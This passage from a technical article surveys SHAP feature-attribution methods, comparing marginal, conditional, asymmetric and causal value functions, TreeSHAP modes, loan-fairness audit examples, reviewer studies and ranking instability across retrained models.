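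Kumar and colleagues imagine B as a sensitive attribute and C as a harmless-looking feature that matches it perfectly. With the numbers above, two auditors of effectively the same model would rank its features differently. An auditor who lists only A and B would report B as the most important feature, with a score of 4.5, while one who lists all three would put A on top and report 2.5 for B.

The marginal version avoids this problem if the fitted model doesn't use the copy, because the copy then scores zero and the other columns' scores don't change. But if the copy was in the table during training, the model may use it, and the marginal scores then depend on how training divided the weight between the two columns.

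One fix is to treat B and C as a group. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, describe several group-based rules, including the Owen value, which divides the total among groups and then each group's share among its members. The Owen value would give A its original 3.5, and B and C 2.25 each. The analyst still has to decide which features belong together, and this is easy for exact copies but harder when correlations are moderate.

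Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed using causal knowledge instead. Their asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry axiom and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If B determines C, then C always comes after B and scores zero. The scores of A and B then return to 3.5 and 4.5, their values without C, as Kumar and colleagues write, but only if C must also come after A. If C only has to come after B, three orders in the table qualify, and averaging over them gives A 3 and B 5. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores are sensitive to how much causal knowledge the analyst puts in. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) nevertheless advocates asymmetric values for tables with very many features, such as gene measurements.

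Sometimes one column determines another but not the reverse, as a full postal address determines a city. *RelShap* (2026) works through a linear model with such a pair. The calculation fills in x₂ exactly when only the determining feature x₁ is known, but fills in x₁ from the whole dataset when only x₂ is known. Compared with the marginal version, this moves half of x₂'s score to x₁. The analyst must know the rule connecting the columns to use this method.

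### Inputs that cannot occur

The marginal version is unreliable whenever it combines values that never occur together. Kumar and colleagues give an example with two independent features, X₁ and X₂, and a third, X₃ = X₁ × X₂. Analysts often add such products to help simple models represent interactions.

Suppose we want to explain the model's output for the row (1, 2, 2). To compute the marginal worth of X₁ and X₂ together, we keep their values and take X₃ from other rows, so we may run the model on (1, 2, −0.7). That input breaks the rule that X₃ equals X₂, so the model's output for it is as arbitrary as its output for two thermometer readings that disagree.

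Two models that agree on every possible row can have different marginal SHAP scores. One returns x₃, and the other multiplies x₁ by x₂. Both predict 2 for this row, and both have an average prediction of 0. The marginal scores are 0, 0 and 2 for the first model, and 1, 1 and 0 for the second. These scores describe the two formulas correctly, but an analyst could not tell from any observation which formula is right. The conditional scores are ⅓, ⅓ and 1⅓ for both models. X₃ scores highest because knowing it is enough to determine the prediction, while X₁ and X₂ must both be known.

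A dishonest developer can exploit the difference between realistic rows and the artificial rows that KernelSHAP generates. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminated illegally on realistic rows but behaved differently on the artificial ones. KernelSHAP's explanations made these models look fair.

### What TreeSHAP computes

For forests and other models made of trees, most analysts use TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm in the shap package. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) introduced the package's tool for it, TreeExplainer, in *Explainable AI for Trees*. They estimated that explaining their kidney-disease dataset with general-purpose sampling methods would have taken almost two days of processor time for basic scores, and more than three years for scores of interactions between pairs of features. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees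 to avoid evaluating every set of features, and its scores have no sampling error. It has two modes, which use different value functions.

In the path-dependent mode, the algorithm sends the row down each tree, following the row's own branch at splits on known features. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training rows that took it. Filom and colleagues show that this method estimates neither the conditional nor the marginal values, however large the dataset. Lundberg and colleagues had presented it as a way to compute conditional averages, and Kumar and colleagues also class it as conditional.

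Their example uses two trees that compute the same function of x₁ and x₂. The prediction is 2.03 if x₂ is negative. If x₂ is positive, the prediction is 1 when x₁ is negative and 2 when x₁ is positive. One tree splits on x₂ first and the other splits on x₁ first. The rows fall into four groups:

| | x₁ negative | x₁ positive |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ positive | 27% of rows, prediction 1 | 39% of rows, prediction 2 |
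| x₂ negative | 33% of rows, prediction 2.03 | 1% of rows, prediction 2.03 |

The average prediction is 1.74, so the 27 percent of rows with a prediction of 1 are 0.74 below it. Applying each method to those rows divides the shortfall as follows. (The conditional scores assume that only the sign of each feature carries information about the other.)

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
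| Path-dependent, tree that splits on x₂ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on x₁ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree | −0.382 | −0.358 |

The path-dependent mode attributes most of the shortfall to x₁ in one tree and to x₂ in the other because of how it weights the branches. When a tree splits on x₂ first, the weights at that split are each branch's share of all rows, even if x₁ is known, which matches the marginal value function. The weights at the lower split on x₁ are each branch's share of the rows with positive x₂, which matches the conditional value function. If the tree splits on x₁ first, the weights for x₁ match the marginal value function and those for x₂ match the conditional one.

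Training could plausibly produce either tree, because Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two possible first splits reduce the variance by almost the same amount. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another pair of trees with identical predictions but different path-dependent scores. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to an implicit assumption that the feature in a split is independent of the other features.

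The path-dependent mode also assigns a score of zero to any feature that appears in no tree, because the trees contain no record of that feature's values. If a model uses only x₁, a correlated x₂ would score zero even though its true conditional score might be large.

The interventional mode estimates marginal values. It fills in missing features from a background dataset that the analyst supplies, without regard to the joint distribution (*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, 2022). Its scores depend only on the model's predictions, so the two trees above would get the same scores, but it evaluates the trees on impossible inputs. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, while the expected squared error shrinks in inverse proportion. The SHAP documentation advises 100 to 1,000 rows.

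Lundberg and colleagues made the path-dependent mode the default in 2019, and the package later switched to the interventional mode. Since version 0.47, the default has been "auto", which selects the interventional mode if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. So two people using default settings to explain the same prediction from the same forest can get different scores if only one of them supplies background data. A report of SHAP values from a tree model should therefore state the mode, the package version and the background data.

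Filom and colleagues calculate marginal scores without a background dataset for models from CatBoost, a software library whose trees use the same split across each level. They use the share of training rows at the end of each branch instead. Their algorithm computes the scores for every branch in advance and then looks them up. Other kinds of tree would still need background data, because the trained trees don't store all the proportions that the formula requires.

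### Estimating conditional values

Calculating true conditional scores requires an estimate of v(S) for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each extra feature, from 128 for 7 features to 16,384 for 14. Olsen and Christensen describe two general approaches. One models how the features vary together, draws plausible values for the features outside S and averages the resulting predictions. The other trains a second model to predict the original model's output from the features in S alone. This works because the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error.

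The second approach is usually more accurate when each set of features has its own model, but that can mean training thousands of models. Olsen and Christensen used TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It takes a table of examples as input and predicts new rows at once, so it doesn't need retraining for each set of features.

The researchers first tested TabPFN on simulated data with eight normally distributed features, for which they could calculate the correct scores. TabPFN beat the other regression methods. Methods that assumed normal distributions did better still, but their assumption was correct for this data, and they became notably worse when the researchers used a different distribution.

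The correct scores were unknown for five real datasets, so Olsen and Christensen measured the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the estimates of v(S). A smaller gap indicates better estimates, though even perfect estimates leave some gap because most feature sets lack some information. In a dataset on abalone, the continuous measurements have an average correlation of 0.89. Treating the features as independent gave a gap of 9.14 on the full version of this dataset. The best earlier method reduced it to 1.18 and took about 12 hours. TabPFN reached 1.14 in about four minutes, but it ran on a graphics processor, while the earlier method ran on an ordinary one.

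TabPFN did less well when the original model's output changed in steps, as a random forest's does. On a wine dataset, where the original model was a random forest, TabPFN's lowest error was 0.129, compared with 0.145 when assuming independence and 0.071 when training a separate forest for each set of features. TabPFN therefore reduced the error by only about a fifth as much as the separate forests did, a larger gap than Olsen and Christensen suggest when they call it slightly worse than tree-based methods in such cases. They recommend choosing an estimator that resembles the model being explained.

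Conditional scores still take a long time to compute, even with these savings. For a model with 14 features, TabPFN took about three days to explain 162 predictions, compared with 35 days for a more accurate tree-based method. A faster setting took 11 hours and was only slightly less accurate. With many more features, analysts must use a random sample of the sets, which adds sampling error. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* develops bootstrap methods to measure that error.

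In *Corr-SHAP*, El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026) propose an approximation that takes less computation. Corr-SHAP assumes the features are jointly normal, which gives a simple formula for the expected values of missing features. It samples sets of highly correlated features less often, because it treats them as redundant, and then reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

By default, Corr-SHAP fills in each missing feature with its expected value instead of averaging predictions over many plausible values. This shortcut makes no difference for a linear model, but it can for trees. Suppose a model returns 1 when x₁ is above 1.5 and 0 otherwise. As before, x₂ = 2 and the correlation is 0.9. The expected value of x₁ is 1.8, so the shortcut gives v = 1. The correct value is 0.75, the probability that x₁ is above 1.5.

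El Hamdi and colleagues tested Corr-SHAP with boosted-tree models on two medical datasets and two simulated ones. In one simulation, four features had correlations of about 0.99 and the outcome depended only on the sign of the first. Corr-SHAP spread the importance over all four, while the other methods concentrated it on one or two. Conditional scores should share importance among near-copies, but the sharing doesn't establish that the amounts are right. The researchers compared Corr-SHAP mainly with other approximations. They included no comparison with correct conditional scores and no table of running times, so their claims of better accuracy at equal speed lack direct support.

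### Confidence intervals

All these methods produce estimates, but most software reports them without a margin of error. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for a global version of the conditional score, which is found by applying the Shapley rule to the variance of the model's predictions that each set of features can explain.

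One of Gnasso's simulations uses the model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₃. A third feature, x₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ but isn't in the formula. The term 2x₁ has a variance of 4, and x₂ alone can explain 0.8² × 4 = 2.56 of it. The conditional score of x₂ is half of that, 1.28, because x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is known. The conditional score of x₁ is 2.72. The marginal scores are 4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

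With 500 rows, x₂ was statistically significant in all 60 repetitions under the conditional method and in 5 percent under the marginal method, about the rate expected by chance. Statistical significance therefore has a different meaning in each version. A safer reading of the conditional result is that x₂ carries information about the predictions. Gnasso describes that result as a statement about how the model uses its features, but in this example x₂ is highly significant even though the model does not use it at all.

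A 95 percent interval should contain the true score in 95 percent of repetitions. Gnasso's intervals did so in 91 to 96 percent when the features were independent, but when two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73 percent for one and 68 percent for the other. Adding data doesn't solve this, because the method underestimates how much the scores of near-copies vary from sample to sample. Coverage also fell to 80 and 88 percent for the affected pair when the method assumed the wrong form of dependence.

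The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of features. Gnasso considers the method practical for a few dozen features but computationally demanding beyond about 100. For features with correlations of roughly 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends either estimating the uncertainty by repeated resampling or reporting one score for the whole group.

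## Explaining a loan decision with different SHAP versions

Many features in lenders' data are correlated. People with higher incomes tend to borrow more, and both income and debt vary from one postcode to the next. Marginal and conditional SHAP values can therefore explain the same loan decision differently, and people act on these explanations. A rejected applicant may try to change whatever scored highest, and an auditor may clear a model because a protected trait, such as ethnicity, scored zero.

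### One applicant, two explanations

Suppose a lender's model predicts a 30 percent risk of default for people who live in a certain district and 10 percent for otherwise similar people who live elsewhere. The lender rejects anyone above 25 percent. Half of all applicants live in the district, and half have a protected trait that isn't an input to the model. But 90 percent of applicants with the trait live in the district, compared with 10 percent of those without it. Postcode is therefore a proxy for the trait, meaning it carries much of the same information.

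One applicant, who has the trait and lives in the district, has a predicted risk of 30 percent. The average is 20 percent, and SHAP divides the difference of 10 percentage points. An auditor can score the trait only by adding it to the table as an extra column.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk with neither feature known | 20 | 20 |
| Expected risk with only postcode known | 30 | 30 |
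| Expected risk with only the trait known | 20 | 28 |
| Expected risk with both known | 30 | 30 |
| **Score of postcode** | **10** | **6** |
| **Score of the trait** | **0** | **4** |

Both columns describe the same model, which rejects 90 percent of people with the trait and 10 percent of people without it.

### The case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate the facts about a person from the numbers entered into the program. The entered numbers cause the output, whatever causes what in the person's life. To find the effect of one entry, we can change it and leave the others alone, so its value shouldn't affect how we fill in the rest. This leads to the marginal value function, which requires no knowledge of how income, debt and postcode influence each other. On this view the trait should score zero, because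 entering a different value for it would not change the output. Janzing and colleagues consider it a mistake to "improve" SHAP by estimating conditional values more accurately.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that Shapley's axioms don't single out one correct explanation, because they don't specify which value function to use. The researchers fitted a model that used only three of the ten features in data on 442 diabetes patients. The conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They warn that in a fairness review, such a score could convince people that a model responds to a feature it was built to ignore. The applicant's 4 points for the trait could mislead an auditor in the same way.

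They also object that conditional values are hard to estimate in practice. The simplest method is to average the predictions for rows that share the known values. But an applicant's exact income and debt may each occur only once in the data. If every value is unique, the only matching row is the applicant's own, so knowing any single feature fixes the prediction. All the features then get equal scores, however the model uses them. Accepting similar rows as matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

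### The case for conditional values

The marginal version can run the model on people who could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, in which "never married" is combined with "husband". In lending, the marginal version can combine a small loan with the monthly repayments on a large one. The model's predictions for such applicants are weak evidence of how it treats real ones.

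The marginal and conditional versions of SHAP can disagree even about the direction of an effect. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) studied a boosted-tree model of mortgage default. They trained it on 12,696 rows, with 28 features calculated from a year of daily account balances and transactions. Marginal and conditional scores agreed closely for features that were nearly independent of the rest and differed widely for strongly dependent ones. Aas and colleagues then sorted the features into 12 correlated groups and added up the scores in each. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most under the conditional version and lowered it most under the marginal version.

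They trust the conditional explanation more because of their simulations. In one with ten skewed features, their estimates had an average error of 0.20, compared with 1.18 for KernelSHAP. They measured this error against exact conditional values, so the simulations show that their method estimates conditional values well. Janzing and colleagues would reply that conditional values are the wrong quantity to estimate.

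A test by Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, avoids this circularity and is relevant to fraud, where models look for combinations of values that don't belong together. They simulated 10,000 rows with 20 features. In 99 percent of the rows the features were either all close to 0 or all close to 1, while in the remaining rows the first five had the opposite value from the other 15. A forest designed to find anomalies identified the odd rows perfectly. A correct explanation should give the five highest scores to the first five features. Marginal values failed to do so for a quarter of the odd rows when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. The marginal calculation had filled in missing features from other rows, creating the very mismatches that the forest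 was looking for. (Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their simulated data, whereas a bank would have to estimate it.)

In their other experiment, they trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to sex. The new model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 percent of people, but its overall marginal score for sex was zero. The two models' conditional scores remained similar. A lender could likewise replace a protected trait with a proxy, a formula that reconstructs the trait from other features. The trait's marginal score would fall to zero, but the decisions would stay the same.

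### Choosing by purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right version depends on what the user wants to learn. Marginal values suit someone who wants to know how a model responds to its inputs, and conditional values suit someone studying the relationships in the data.

To compare explanations of loan decisions, researchers trained a logistic regression to predict default, using records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP values, then set up to ten features to their averages, one after another, in the order of each ranking. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. The test favours marginal values almost by design, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score equals how much the output falls when that feature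 is set to its average. The test also treats each feature as if the applicant could change it separately, but age was one of the features, and paying off a debt may change several others.

For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. Marginal values recovered more than they had with the lasso when the model was an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features. Changing the model can therefore give some of the same improvement as changing the SHAP version.

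For the rejected applicant, the marginal explanation describes the lender's model better, since it attributes risk to postcode and gives the trait a score of zero. But the postcode score doesn't measure the effect of a different address. Changing the postcode entry would cut the predicted risk by 20 points, twice the score, because SHAP compares the applicant with the average rather than with someone outside the district.

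A regulator looking for proxies might prefer the conditional explanation. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a model that predicted five-year mortality without using body mass index. When they included body mass index in the conditional explanation, it received some of the importance and the other features received less. But they note that an analyst could also find proxies by checking correlations directly.

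### Adding causal knowledge

Conditional values treat a correlation the same way whether one feature causes the other or something else causes both. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) instead defines v(S) as the average prediction if someone set the features in S to their known values and the other features responded as they would in the real world. Under this definition, changing a person's income might also change their debt. Janzing and colleagues also speak of interventions, but they mean changing an input to the model.

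Frye, Rowat and Feige's asymmetric values still use the conditional value function but add causes before their effects. The table gives the trait's score for the same applicant under three assumptions about why the trait and postcode are correlated. Postcode gets the rest of the 10 points in each case.

| Assumption | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trait affects where people live, for example through discrimination by landlords | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
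| Family background affects both | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Where people live affects the trait | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The data are identical in all three cases, so the analyst must get the causal knowledge elsewhere. Asymmetric values require at least a partial ordering of causes and effects. For causal values, the analyst must also decide whether features with no clear order influence each other or share a hidden cause. Both methods need the same kind of estimates as conditional values. Heskes and colleagues assumed that the features were jointly normal, which is doubtful for incomes and debts.

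The ordering can change the scores a lot. On census data, Frye, Rowat and Feige placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex scored fairly low in the ordinary conditional version but highest in the asymmetric one, because it predicts several of the later features.

The order can also reflect a judgement about fairness. If a regulator accepts postcode as a legitimate reason for charging more, an auditor can put postcode first, and the trait then scores zero because it adds nothing. Otherwise, the trait goes first and scores 8.

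Heskes and colleagues point out that asymmetric values can change sharply even when the assumed causal link has no effect. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent on-off features is on. For a prediction of 1, each feature scores ¼. Declaring that the first feature precedes the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and ½, although neither feature affects the other. The symmetric causal values stay at ¼ each under the same assumed order.

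### What a zero score can establish

In 2019, women appeared to receive lower Apple Card credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an explicit input. Cickovic and Serafino mention the case in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff. A marginal SHAP score of zero for gender would have been accurate, but it would not have addressed the complaint that women were getting lower limits.

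If a trait's marginal score is zero for every applicant, an auditor can reasonably conclude that the model does not respond directly to the trait, but not that it treats people with and without the trait alike. In the lending example, the trait scores zero for everyone, yet people with it are nine times as likely to be rejected. An auditor can conclude even less from a zero for a single applicant, because a feature the model responds to may still score zero when its value is average.

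A conditional score of zero can mislead too. Suppose another model adds 10 points for living in the district and subtracts 10 for using a certain bank, and the bank is an equally good proxy for the trait. For an applicant who has the trait, lives in the district and uses the bank, the two effects cancel and the trait's conditional score is zero. A conditional score above zero doesn't prove discrimination either. If the model relied on existing debt instead of postcode, and debt was correlated with the trait, the trait would still get part of debt's score.

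*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a different way to use a model's SHAP values, in which an auditor trains a second model to predict the protected trait from them. If the second model does better than chance, the first model reaches its decisions differently for different groups. In the original lending example, the marginal score of postcode is +10 inside the district and −10 outside it, which predicts the trait correctly 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The method also detects the model with two cancelling proxies, even though that model gives both groups the same average prediction. It cannot settle whether a difference is justified. It also requires the applicants' traits, and an auditor who has those can also compare rejection rates directly.

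### Do the explanations help reviewers?

These arguments assume that people understand the scores and use them well. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight versions of SHAP. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) Of the 37 participants, five were professional fraud analysts, and nearly half rated their knowledge of machine learning as high. They completed 3,735 case reviews on five datasets, covering card fraud, home-equity loans, German credit applications, income and maternal health. The predictions came from logistic regression and boosted trees.

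In each review, the participant saw the model's risk score and the case's data and decided between "risk" and "no risk". Most reviews also included a chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values and short written reasons based on them. For comparison, some reviews had no explanation. The researchers varied the SHAP version at random without telling participants which one they saw. Participants rated their confidence in each decision and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

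The table gives odds ratios, adjusted for factors such as case difficulty and the participant's experience. For clarity, a ratio above 1 means higher odds of a clear rating than for the average explanation. For confidence and accuracy, it means higher odds of a more confident or a correct decision than with no explanation.

| Version | What replaces a missing feature | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
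|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean baseline | The feature's average | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | Any value in a range, all equally likely | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | Values taken together from a random row | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Joint-marginal | Each value drawn separately from its own column | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | Values from rows similar to the case | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
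| Counterfactual | Values that lead to a chosen prediction | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from rows with predictions in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Participants found the joint-marginal version clearest and tended to find the zero-baseline, uniform and filtered conditional versions confusing. However, the joint-marginal version creates less realistic applicants than the marginal version does, because it ignores even the correlations among the missing features.

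No SHAP version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the joint-marginal version runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Explanations didn't make typical reviews faster either, and the median review took 16 percent longer with the zero baseline.

The conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions substantially raised participants' confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a warning sign, but it doesn't directly show that participants followed the model more often when it was wrong. Common automated measures of explanation quality, such as how few features account for most of the score, did not predict higher clarity or confidence.

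The comparison is somewhat unfair to conditional values. To produce explanations within milliseconds, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate each version. The top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation 80 percent of the time for marginal values, but only 63 percent for conditional ones. The researchers left out causal values because these take too long to compute and need strong causal assumptions.

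### A test at the Bank of England

Cickovic and Serafino, who work in the Bank's model review division, tested whether explanation methods could recover a known ranking of features. (The post gives their own views, not the Bank's.) They simulated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, typically at only about 0.20, though a few pairs were more strongly correlated.

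They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network to each dataset. They applied SHAP, permutation importance and two other common methods, and compared the rankings with the true weights. Over 500 repetitions, the rank correlation for the top ten features was close to 1 when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. Some of the three most important features sometimes dropped out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight moved into it.

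Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods are unreliable on realistic data. But part of the disagreement may come from the fitted models. If a forest relies on a correlated stand-in for the relevant feature, a method that describes the forest correctly will produce a "wrong" ranking. Cickovic and Serafino also don't specify which SHAP value function they used. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say every study should report this choice.

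Cickovic and Serafino regard conditional and causal SHAP as too demanding and fragile for routine use. They suggest reporting scores for groups of related features, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, though they admit that defining the groups can require research. Grouping postcode with the trait would give the pair 10 points under either version, but it would hide how those points are divided, which an auditor wants to see.

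They also suggest changing the inputs in structured ways and watching the output. For the applicant in the district, this would show that a different postcode lowers the predicted risk from 30 to 10 percent and that a different trait changes nothing. But the analyst would have to change related inputs together, or these tests would also describe applicants who could not exist.

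## Retraining a model and getting a different top feature

The lending comparisons varied the SHAP version for a fixed model, but retraining the model can also change the ranking, even when the SHAP version stays the same. Many training procedures involve random choices, such as which rows each tree is trained on, and a number called the seed determines those choices. Retraining with a new seed can produce a model that is just as accurate but has a different top feature.

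### Fifty models of the same tumours

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads studied this in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), using the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which describe 569 tumour samples by 30 measurements of their cell nuclei. They trained 50 models with XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. A ranking flip occurs when two models rank the same pair of features in opposite orders. The flip rate is how often that happens, and it can't go much above 50 percent.

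In this dataset, "worst" refers to the largest values among the nuclei in an image. Worst perimeter and worst area carry almost the same information, and each ranked above the other in close to half of the models.

| Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
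| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

For two correlated features to switch order often between models, they must also have similar importance. Let Δ be the average difference between their scores and σ the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a model reverses the average order with probability Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For worst perimeter and worst area, the average scores are 0.940 and 0.901 and Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the probability is 44 percent. At Δ/σ = 2, it would be 2 percent.

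Of the 435 pairs, 162 had flip rates above 10 percent. But each new seed also changed which tumours were in the training and test sets. When Caraker and colleagues held both sets fixed, the number fell to 102. When they also switched off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 seeds gave the same ranking. The flips returned when they trained on different 80 percent subsamples of the data. Fixing the seed therefore makes a ranking reproducible, but training on different data can still change it.

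Some of the flips may come from the SHAP software. The sample code in *The Attribution Impossibility* supplies no background data, so TreeSHAP runs in its path-dependent mode, which can give different scores to trees with identical predictions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same researchers still found unstable rankings when they used the interventional mode in a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026). They repeatedly trained 30 boosted models on the tumour data and kept the best one each time, and the resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of only 0.38.

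Neural networks were even less stable, with 380 of the 435 pairs above the 10 percent threshold. To find out how much of this came from KernelSHAP's random sampling, Caraker and colleagues ran it 20 times on one unchanged network, and only 47 pairs exceeded the threshold. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) also found a neural network less stable than tree models, using a dataset with 47 features. It compared the top five features of two retrained models by dividing the number they shared by the number of distinct features across both lists. The average overlap was 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for the neural network.

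### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues ask whether any ranking could avoid this problem, and set three requirements. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has a higher score in that model. It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model. It is complete if it orders every pair of features without ties.

Suppose one acceptable model scores perimeter above area and another scores area above perimeter. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say perimeter above area. Stability requires the same order for the second model, but faithfulness to that model requires area above perimeter. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

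Under these definitions, the contradiction arises even without completeness. A single ranking faithful to both models would have to put perimeter above area and area above perimeter, which is impossible. Caraker and colleagues say that an analyst can have any two of the three properties, but this is true only if "faithful" means never contradicting a model's order, so that a tie counts as faithful to both models.

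The important question is whether there are acceptable models that rank features in opposite orders. Researchers call a collection of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines it as all the models of a given type whose expected error is at most ε above that of a reference model, where the analyst chooses ε.

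If two features are interchangeable, such a set must contain models that rank them in opposite orders, unless every model scores them equally. Swapping the two inputs of a model that scores them unequally produces a new model with the two scores reversed. The new model is equally accurate because swapping the features doesn't change the distribution of the data. Real features are seldom exactly interchangeable, and when they aren't, their flip rate depends on Δ/σ.

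Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional SHAP values don't avoid the problem when the features have equal causal effects. Their argument holds only if some model gives the features unequal conditional scores, and exact copies always get equal ones. Near-copies can swap ranks, but the gap between their scores is smaller than with marginal SHAP values. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional scores were 1.1 and 0.9 for a model that returns x₁, and would be reversed for a model that returns x₂. That gap is a tenth of the marginal one. The experiments in *The Attribution Impossibility* don't show how often conditional rankings change in practice, because they used the shap package's interventional mode, which Caraker and colleagues acknowledge is not a true conditional method.

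### First movers in boosted trees

A random forest trains its trees independently, but boosting trains them in sequence. Each new tree predicts the errors left by the earlier trees, and the model adds up all their outputs. Caraker and colleagues propose that this creates a first-mover bias, a lasting advantage for whichever correlated feature the first tree happens to split on. That split removes information that the features share, so the other feature has less left to explain and later trees tend to split on the first feature again.

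To estimate the size of the advantage, they assume that the first mover keeps its full signal while the other feature keeps only a fraction 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation. If T splits are divided in that proportion, then

splits on the first mover = T ÷ (2 − ρ²)

splits on the other feature = (1 − ρ²) × T ÷ (2 − ρ²).

If importance is also proportional to the number of splits, the score of the feature chosen first is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's. With a correlation of ρ = 0.9 and 100 splits, the features get about 84 and 16 splits, a ratio of 5.3.

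The measured ratios were much smaller than predicted. In simulations with ρ = 0.9, the ratio of split counts was 2.0 for trees with one split, 1.3 at depth 3, 1.9 at depth 6 and 2.5 at depth 10. This is partly because one split captures only 2/π of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Multiplying ρ² by 2/π in the formula lowers the predicted ratio to 2.1, which is about right for trees with one split, but the formula doesn't fit the deepest trees.

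The feature chosen first also probably doesn't keep its full signal. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If the first step subtracts 0.5X₁, the remaining error is 0.5X₁ + X₂. Its covariance is 1.40 with X₁ and 1.45 with X₂, so the next step should favour X₂. Trees fit step functions rather than straight lines, so they may behave differently, but this example shows that being chosen first doesn't guarantee a feature an advantage in later steps.

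The evidence for first-mover bias is experimental. In the companion paper, Caraker and colleagues simulated 50 features in ten correlated groups. As they added trees to a single boosted model, its importance became more concentrated on one feature in a group. This didn't happen when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models. They also compared one boosted model of about 15,000 trees with an average over separate models. At ρ = 0.9, the rankings from repeated runs had a mean correlation of 0.938 for the large model and 0.977 for the averaged models. But the large model was also less stable when the features were independent, and its predictions were worse, so first-mover bias can't explain all of the difference.

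The lasso can produce a more extreme imbalance. It penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, so swapping one exact copy of a feature for another changes neither the penalty nor the fit. If the lasso keeps only one copy, the other scores zero. But if two features contribute equally and their correlation is below 1, a lasso with unlimited data gives them equal weights, provided the penalty is small enough to keep either. Caraker and colleagues' claim that the ratio is infinite at any positive correlation is therefore too strong.

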